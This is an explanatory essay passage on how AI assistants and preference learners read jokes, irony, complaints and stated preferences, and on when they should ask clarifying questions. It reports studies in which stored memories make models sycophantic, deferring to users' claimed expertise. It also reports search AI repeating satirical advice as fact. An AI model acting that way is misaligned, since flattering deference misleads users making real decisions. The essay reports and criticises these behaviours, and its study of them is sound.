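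If an assistant stores a joke as a fact, the false memory can do harm later by making the assistant too agreeable. Suppose a user finds a £10 note in an old coat and tells their assistant, "I'm basically a financial genius." The assistant stores "user is skilled with money". Six months later, the user asks whether to put their savings into one company's shares, and the assistant defers to their judgment because of the stored memory.

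Several studies suggest this worry is realistic, though they mostly test the effects of stored information in general, not of misread jokes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked models for personal advice with and without a memory profile based on each person's conversations. The profiles raised sycophancy (overly agreeable or flattering advice) by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average.

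In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher figures. They gave 18 models sets of stored memories and asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the cases designed to reveal sycophancy, and deferring to a user's claimed expertise was one of the common failures. These figures don't show how often assistants fail in daily use, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. But switching the memories off substantially reduced the failures, so the memories caused many of them.

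The closest test of a false memory is *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), which asked models about plausible events that were not in their stored memories. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting these inventions without a memory system, but between 22 and 27 with one. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after allowing for length. A misread joke in the notes could therefore influence an answer more than the user's question does.

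Correcting one false memory may not make an assistant much less agreeable, though. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the sycophantic cases occurred with at least three-quarters of the profiles the researchers tried on the same question, and only 5.5% were specific to a few profiles. Much of the effect seems to come from having any profile at all. A false memory's content should matter most when it bears directly on the question, as the supposed financial skill does.

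Limiting which memories an assistant sees may leave out a user's peanut allergy along with the note that they are a financial genius. When Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only the memories most similar to the question, the average rate of sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

### Jokes repeated as advice

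AI search tools have made a related mistake by treating jokes as factual claims. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, an idea taken from an old Reddit joke. Another answer, drawn from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Google replied that very little serious writing exists on how many rocks to eat, and said it had limited the use of satire and humour in these answers.

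The BBC reported in April 2025 that Google's AI had repeated an old April Fool's story about the Welsh town of Cwmbran holding a world record for its roundabouts. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing a spoof ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Google's AI tools and ChatGPT soon repeated it. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, but the tools seemed to take it more seriously after Germain added that it was not satire.

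None of these answers misjudged what anyone values, but they are a useful warning about how a system selects its evidence. Almost everything written about food is serious, but a search for advice on eating rocks finds the few pages that discuss it, and those pages are jokes. A preference learner that searches a person's messages for opinions on an odd subject could also mistake jokes for sincere statements, and nobody could catch the error by looking up the right answer.

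### A joke about an airport

Reading a joke as sincere can harm the speaker more than a bad recommendation would. In January 2010, Paul Chambers was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in South Yorkshire when snow closed it. He told his Twitter followers that the airport had a week and a bit to sort itself out, or he would blow it "sky high". An airport manager came across the tweet several days later. Airport security staff did not consider the threat credible but passed it to the police, who arrested Chambers. A magistrates' court convicted him of sending a menacing message, and he lost his job.

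The High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012). It held that a message is not menacing if it would not frighten the people who receive it or who could reasonably be expected to see it. The context had pointed to a joke from the start. Chambers had posted the message under his own name, to people who followed him, and had given the supposed target more than a week's notice.

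The court's test depends partly on how readers react, but even a joke that terrified every reader would not be evidence that its writer wanted to destroy an airport.

### When a serious speaker isn't believed

In April 1984 the British comedian Tommy Cooper had a heart attack on stage during a live television show. The audience laughed as he collapsed. Cooper had built a career on magic tricks that went wrong, so they reasonably mistook his fall for part of the act.

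Speakers can't always prevent this by saying that they are serious. In *Communication and Convention*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagines an actor whose script has him shout "Fire!" and insist that he means it. Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre. Whatever the actor shouts to show that he is now serious could also have been part of the play. Germain's claim that the hot-dog ranking was not satire has the same weakness, since a joker could have made it too.

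Dismissing a threat can be fatal. The US Secret Service and Department of Education reported in 2002 that in 81% of the 37 school attacks they studied, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. A follow-up study found that some of those who knew had not believed the attack would happen. The 81% figure covers only attacks that took place, so it doesn't show how many alarming remarks are sincere. Most are probably bluster, but someone who ignores them all for that reason will also ignore any that are sincere.

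The same arithmetic applies to pleas for help. Suppose that 2% (an invented figure) of the people who tell a friend "I can't cope any more, ha ha" are in serious trouble. A friend who always laughs along is right 98% of the time but misses everyone who needs help. Counting errors hides this because it treats a missed plea as no worse than unnecessary concern.

Refusals are easy to dismiss when they are funny. An employee asked to organise the office party replies, "I'd rather eat my own shoes." A manager who laughs and writes the employee's name on the list has ignored a sincere refusal. An AI assistant could make the same mistake with "I'm begging you, no more bullet points, I'm losing the will to live." Tao and colleagues' instructions allow the assistant to store the real meaning of such a remark, but by default only as a passing event. The assistant records a lasting preference only if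 the user also states it plainly. An assistant that applied this rule strictly might therefore return to bullet points the following week.

The models tested also forgot things much more often than they over-recorded them. The open-weight models captured only 15% of the reference memories on average, although 54% of what they stored was correct. A developer who makes an assistant more sceptical after one embarrassing false memory may therefore make it forget even more.

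### Is it reasonable to take people at their word?

The American communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in his 2014 truth-default theory that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be a lie. They become suspicious when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive for lying or a conflict with what they already know. Levine thinks this habit serves people well because most communication is honest and a small number of people tell most of the lies. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Serota, Levine and Boster published in 2010, about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous 24 hours, and about 5% accounted for nearly half of the lies reported, though some respondents may have lied in their answers.

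Taking every statement as sincere can produce fewer errors than using a fairly good sarcasm detector. In the earlier example, where 5% of statements were sarcastic, a learner that believes everything misreads 50 statements out of 1,000. A learner that treats every flagged statement as sarcastic misreads 105, because the detector wrongly flags 95 sincere statements and misses 10 sarcastic ones. If all errors are equally bad, believing everything works better until about 11% of statements are sarcastic.

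Levine's defence is strongest for ordinary claims by people who gain nothing by deceiving the listener. A waiter should believe a customer who mentions a nut allergy, and a booking clerk should believe a passenger who asks for a window seat. The defence is much weaker for paid surveys, where respondents can earn the reward faster by not reading the questions.

The theory is also about lying, but many of the errors in this section involve no lie. A colleague who says "I love early meetings" with a groan is being honest with anyone who hears the groan. Levine's argument gives listeners a reason to believe what a speaker means, but they still have to work out the meaning.

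Unusual claims need more caution even when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that one American in 100,000 is licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, that 99% of respondents answer truthfully, and that the other 1% say yes half the time. For every licensed respondent who says yes, about 500 unlicensed ones do too. A researcher who trusts every answer will be right about more than 99% of the sample but wrong about almost everyone who claims a licence, so even a true claim needs further evidence, such as the licence itself.

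## How should a learner combine different kinds of utterance, and when should it ask?

A learner has to check one utterance against others, and against what the person does, because no document can prove that someone values honesty or likes early meetings. By contrast, a researcher who doubts that a survey respondent can operate a nuclear submarine can ask to see their licence.

It would be convenient to give each kind of utterance a fixed weight, such as 1 for a plain statement, 0.5 for a complaint and 0.1 for a joke. The formula that Jeon and colleagues use to combine several pieces of evidence shows why this can't work. It multiplies their formula for a single choice over all $n$ things the person has said or done:

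$$P(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(o_i))\big)}{\sum_{o \in O_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(o))\big)}$$

How much each choice counts depends on $O_i$, the things the person could have said or done instead, and on $\beta_i$, how reliably they choose well in that situation. Both vary with the speaker and the audience. The formula has no separate weight for each kind of utterance.

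In the invented figures from earlier examples, "I love early meetings" had a likelihood ratio of 10 on a form about meeting times, 1.8 in conversation and 1.3 in a job interview. A joke that relied on a prejudice had a ratio of 5. The statement was stronger evidence than the joke only on the form, so a rule that statements always count for more than jokes would be wrong in the other two settings.

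### Where to start with a stranger

A learner that has just met someone still needs starting assumptions. The table lists suggested ones, which the learner should revise as it gets to know the speaker.

| Kind of utterance | Best evidence of | What most often misleads | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement about oneself | What the speaker believes about themselves | Poor self-knowledge, or a claim nearly everyone would make | Something the speaker gave up for it |
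| Description of what is good | What the speaker would want in new situations | Features the speaker left out | A choice that fits it somewhere new |
| Instruction or request | What the speaker wants done now | Treating it as a standing rule | A stated reason, or the same request in other circumstances |
| Refusal | What the learner may not do | Ritual politeness | A second refusal |
| Praise or thanks | A good feeling about something specific | Routine courtesy | A detail that courtesy didn't require |
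| Complaint or swearing | Annoyance at that moment | A bad day or a short temper | The same complaint on a good day |
| Exaggeration | Whether the speaker is for or against | Judging importance by the wording | What the speaker would give up |
| Irony | What the speaker scorns | Reversing the whole sentence | An earlier remark that the speaker could be echoing |
| Joke | What the speaker expects listeners to know | Treating the literal content as a wish | The same point made seriously |
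| Hedged preference | Which option the speaker leans towards | A strong preference put politely | What the speaker tells a friend |
| Promise or consent | What the speaker now owes or allows | Mistaking agreement for enthusiasm | Doing it again when free not to |
| Statement for an audience | Which side the speaker is on | Storing each claim as a conviction | The same view in private |

### Ten statements or one slogan?

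Jeon and colleagues' multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know what the person values. Suppose a learner gives a one in ten chance that a neighbour cares about wildlife, then hears ten independent remarks, each 1.5 times as likely if the neighbour cares as if they don't. The combined ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises the probability to 0.87. If the neighbour instead repeats one slogan from a badge ten times, the ratio stays near 1.5 and the probability reaches only 0.14, because whatever led the neighbour to say the slogan once, whether conviction or a liking for the badge, also explains the other nine times.

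Most real statements fall somewhere in between. A rough correction divides the total evidence, measured in logarithms, by a factor that grows with the correlation $\rho$ between statements:

$$\log(\text{combined ratio}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(\text{ratio}_i)}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the neighbour's ten remarks reduces their combined ratio from 58 to 8.4, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2.1. At a correlation of 0.1, the neighbour's remarks can never count for more than ten independent ones, however many there are. These results are exact only for normally distributed evidence with equal correlations.

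Combining different kinds of evidence is especially useful because they tend to mislead for different reasons. Suppose a train passenger says she likes the quiet carriage, mutters "for God's sake" when someone takes a call there, and thanks a student for going out to the corridor to talk. She could be mistaken about herself, the muttering could come from a bad morning, and the thanks could be good manners, but all three would have to happen together for all the evidence to mislead. If she had instead said three times that she likes the quiet carriage, a single mistake about herself could make all three statements wrong.

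### When words and conduct disagree

A bank customer tells a budgeting app "I want to save" and then spends everything by the end of the month. It is better for the app to list explanations for both facts and compare them than to always believe words, and record a keen saver, or always believe conduct, and record someone who doesn't care about saving. The figures here are invented, and the last column is the product of the first three, scaled to add up to 1.

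| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of saying it | Probability of spending everything | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save but gives in to temptation | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wants to save but has nothing left after rent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Isn't much interested in saving | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

There is a 0.70 probability that the customer wants to save, but the app still doesn't know how to help. Locking some money away each payday would suit a customer who gives in to temptation, but a customer with nothing to spare could end up unable to pay the rent. The app would learn more from checking what the customer spent the money on than from deciding whether to trust words or conduct in general.

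An action can also be a message. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song because they fear the music service will play too many similar ones. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people and found that a majority had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence their own recommendations. If the listener says "I love that song" but skips it, their words are better evidence of their taste, and the skip is evidence of what they want to hear next.

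### How clever should the interpretation be?

A learner that looks for hidden reasons behind what people do can find reasons that aren't there. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions a robot might make about a person it is learning from. A "literal" person pursues their own goal, and a "pedagogic" person chooses actions that will teach the robot.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it's fine. Suppose the robot starts from even odds. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a two-thirds chance the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, even though the evidence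 is weak if the person was just walking to work.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff, $U$. Write $H_L$ and $H_P$ for the literal and pedagogic person, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ for the robots that assume each of them:

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person's actions help the literal robot at least as much as a literal person's do. So a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

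They then tested the robots on routes that 60 people had taken across a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the robots had to infer which were safe. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

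Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it as the model expects. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of people who weren't asked to teach, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

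A model that predicts people better can still lead to worse inferences about what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small artificial dataset, retold here as a dinner party. Three guests like the soup, and one of them calls it "fine". Six dislike it, and two of them call it "fine". A model with these exact rates makes "fine" equally likely from both groups, so a host who starts at even odds learns nothing from the word. A less accurate model that exaggerates how often unhappy guests say "fine" leads the host to the right answer, that two-thirds of the guests who say it dislike the soup. But the less accurate model gives the better inference only because the host's prior was also wrong. A host who knew that twice as many guests disliked the soup as liked it would do better with the accurate model.

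These results give a learner reason to be careful about inferring too much from what people leave out. They don't support taking irony at face value, because the literal robot still infers goals by considering why a person would choose a certain route, and the experiment involved walking across tiles rather than talking.

Sumers and colleagues partly address the problem in their study of mushroom guides. The listener that inferred how many patches the guide had in mind earned an average of 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Two listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. Even the listener that was given the true number earned only 0.93, because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly. The gains came from instructions, not descriptions, so a learner should put more effort into interpretation when the literal meaning leaves the choice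 open. It should also keep considering several models of the speaker.

### Speakers who know that a machine is listening

People also change what they say to suit the learner. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study, the average score for an analytical approach was 5.42 out of 7 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have passed only when assessed by the AI.

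A learner can't correct this distortion by subtracting a standard amount, because it depends on what people think the learner wants. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and the participants presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human.

People also act differently when they believe they are training an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that people who believed their choices would train an AI held out for fairer splits, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after the training had ended, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when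 training AI*, an article from the researchers' university. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) report three further experiments in which people training an AI rejected unfair offers although accepting them would have earned more. The researchers describe this as people passing their biases on to AI. But if a learner is meant to infer what people endorse, rather than how they would act unobserved, choices made to set an example may be the better evidence.

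A learner's predictions can also influence the person's choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could give up a guaranteed reward in a game where an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. When the AI repeatedly predicted that they would keep the reward, they gave it up less and less often, which made the AI look more accurate.

Someone who wants a particular result can misreport on purpose. A person who likes slightly shorter answers from a chatbot might rate every long one as terrible, to pull the average down. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for training on many people's ratings give raters a reason to misreport. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost worthless to the group.

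The best remedy is to give people an honest way to get what they want. A music service could offer a button for "play this, but don't recommend more like it", so that nobody would need to skip a song they like just to avoid similar recommendations.

### Book, leave out or ask?

An unsure learner can ask, but questions take up the person's time. For the colleague who said "I love early meetings," a learner that ignored irony put the probability that the colleague likes them at 0.90, and one that allowed for irony put it at 0.44. Suppose the penalty is 10 for booking an early meeting for someone who dislikes them, 4 for not booking one for someone who would have liked it, and 1.5 for asking. If $p$ is the probability that the colleague likes early meetings, and the colleague would answer truthfully, the expected penalties are $10(1-p)$ for booking, $4p$ for not booking, and 1.5 for asking.

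| Probability | Book | Leave out | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 1.50 | Book |
| 0.44 | 5.60 | 1.76 | 1.50 | Ask |

With these costs, the learner should ask whenever the probability is between 0.375 and 0.85. But the rule can fail if the probability is wrong. The learner that ignored irony misread the remark, so it calculates an expected cost of 1 for booking the meeting, when the true figure is 5.6, and books it without asking.

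The general rule comes from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given the learner's present beliefs $b$, and $V(b_y)$ its value after hearing answer $y$. The net value of a question $q$ that costs $c$ is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

At 0.44, the question about early meetings has a net value of 1.76 minus 1.5, or 0.26. Dong and colleagues had models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

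Whether to ask also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the colleague can decline the early meeting with one click, so that a wrong booking carries a loss of 1 instead of 10, then booking it with a 0.44 probability of being right has an expected loss of 0.56, and the question isn't worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes such corrections into account. On household tasks where it couldn't rely on later corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users, however, and a new employee may be less willing than a simulated user to decline a manager's invitation.

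Repeated decisions favour asking. If one answer would settle ten weekly meetings and the colleague would never complain, booking them all at a probability of 0.90 has an expected loss of 10, compared with 1.5 for asking.

### The answer is another utterance

The calculation assumed a truthful answer, but a colleague who dislikes early meetings may say "Yes, that's fine!" to be agreeable. Suppose 20% of such people would do so, while everyone who likes early meetings says yes. If the probability that the colleague likes early meetings is 0.44, a learner that asks would book an unwanted meeting 11% of the time. This raises the expected loss from asking by 1.12, to 2.62, compared with 1.76 for leaving the meeting out. With these losses, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of people who dislike early meetings would hide it.

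How a learner words a question can therefore matter more than whether it asks. People may answer yes to "You like early meetings, don't you?" out of politeness, whereas either answer to "Would eight or ten suit you better?" is equally acceptable.

A learner also has to choose what to ask about. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the kind of feedback that should reduce the robot's uncertainty most. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons between two options were better later, for fine-tuning. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to ask a sequence of questions. They started with complete user profiles, removed the answers step by step, and taught the model to recover them. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to choosing questions by uncertainty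 alone, because a question can reveal a lot about someone without affecting the decision. For example, learning a colleague's life history would greatly reduce uncertainty about them but might not help settle a meeting time.

A question can be worth asking even when the learner is sure of the answer, if the answer would give it permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its possible actions. For example, a calendar program that is 99% sure its user would agree to share her calendar still needs her to say yes before sharing it.

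### Do language models ask?

Language models rarely ask when they should. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. A request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, for example, might become "Help me work on this article." GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. Newer models have replaced all three, but results for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B show that prompting and training can change this behavior.

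| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked about the vaguest requests | Asked about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training on which questions are useful | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often, but almost regardless of whether it needed to. Training taught it to recognize when it needed to ask. The simulated users in this test always cooperated, and Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real people, who give partial answers or refuse to elaborate.

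Models also tend to ignore the penalty for asking a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gave several models a stated penalty from 1 to 10. The best policy was to ask when the penalty was below about 5.3 and otherwise act without asking, but no model followed it. One version of Qwen always asked, and Llama asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Building the penalty into the decision works better. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) did this for a web agent that learns preferences for future tasks. When the penalty was removed, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net benefit fell.

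A person's tolerance for questions is itself a preference that the learner has to learn. The simulated users in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) include some who want no questions at all, some who will answer only at the start of a task and some who accept only multiple choice. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could learn such preferences over four months of simulated life, with users modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Assistants with memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than assistants with no memory. An assistant that kept notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but applied preferences in settings where they didn't belong. For example, a user who says "just send it, stop checking with me" about work emails may still want the assistant to check before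 it writes to their mother.
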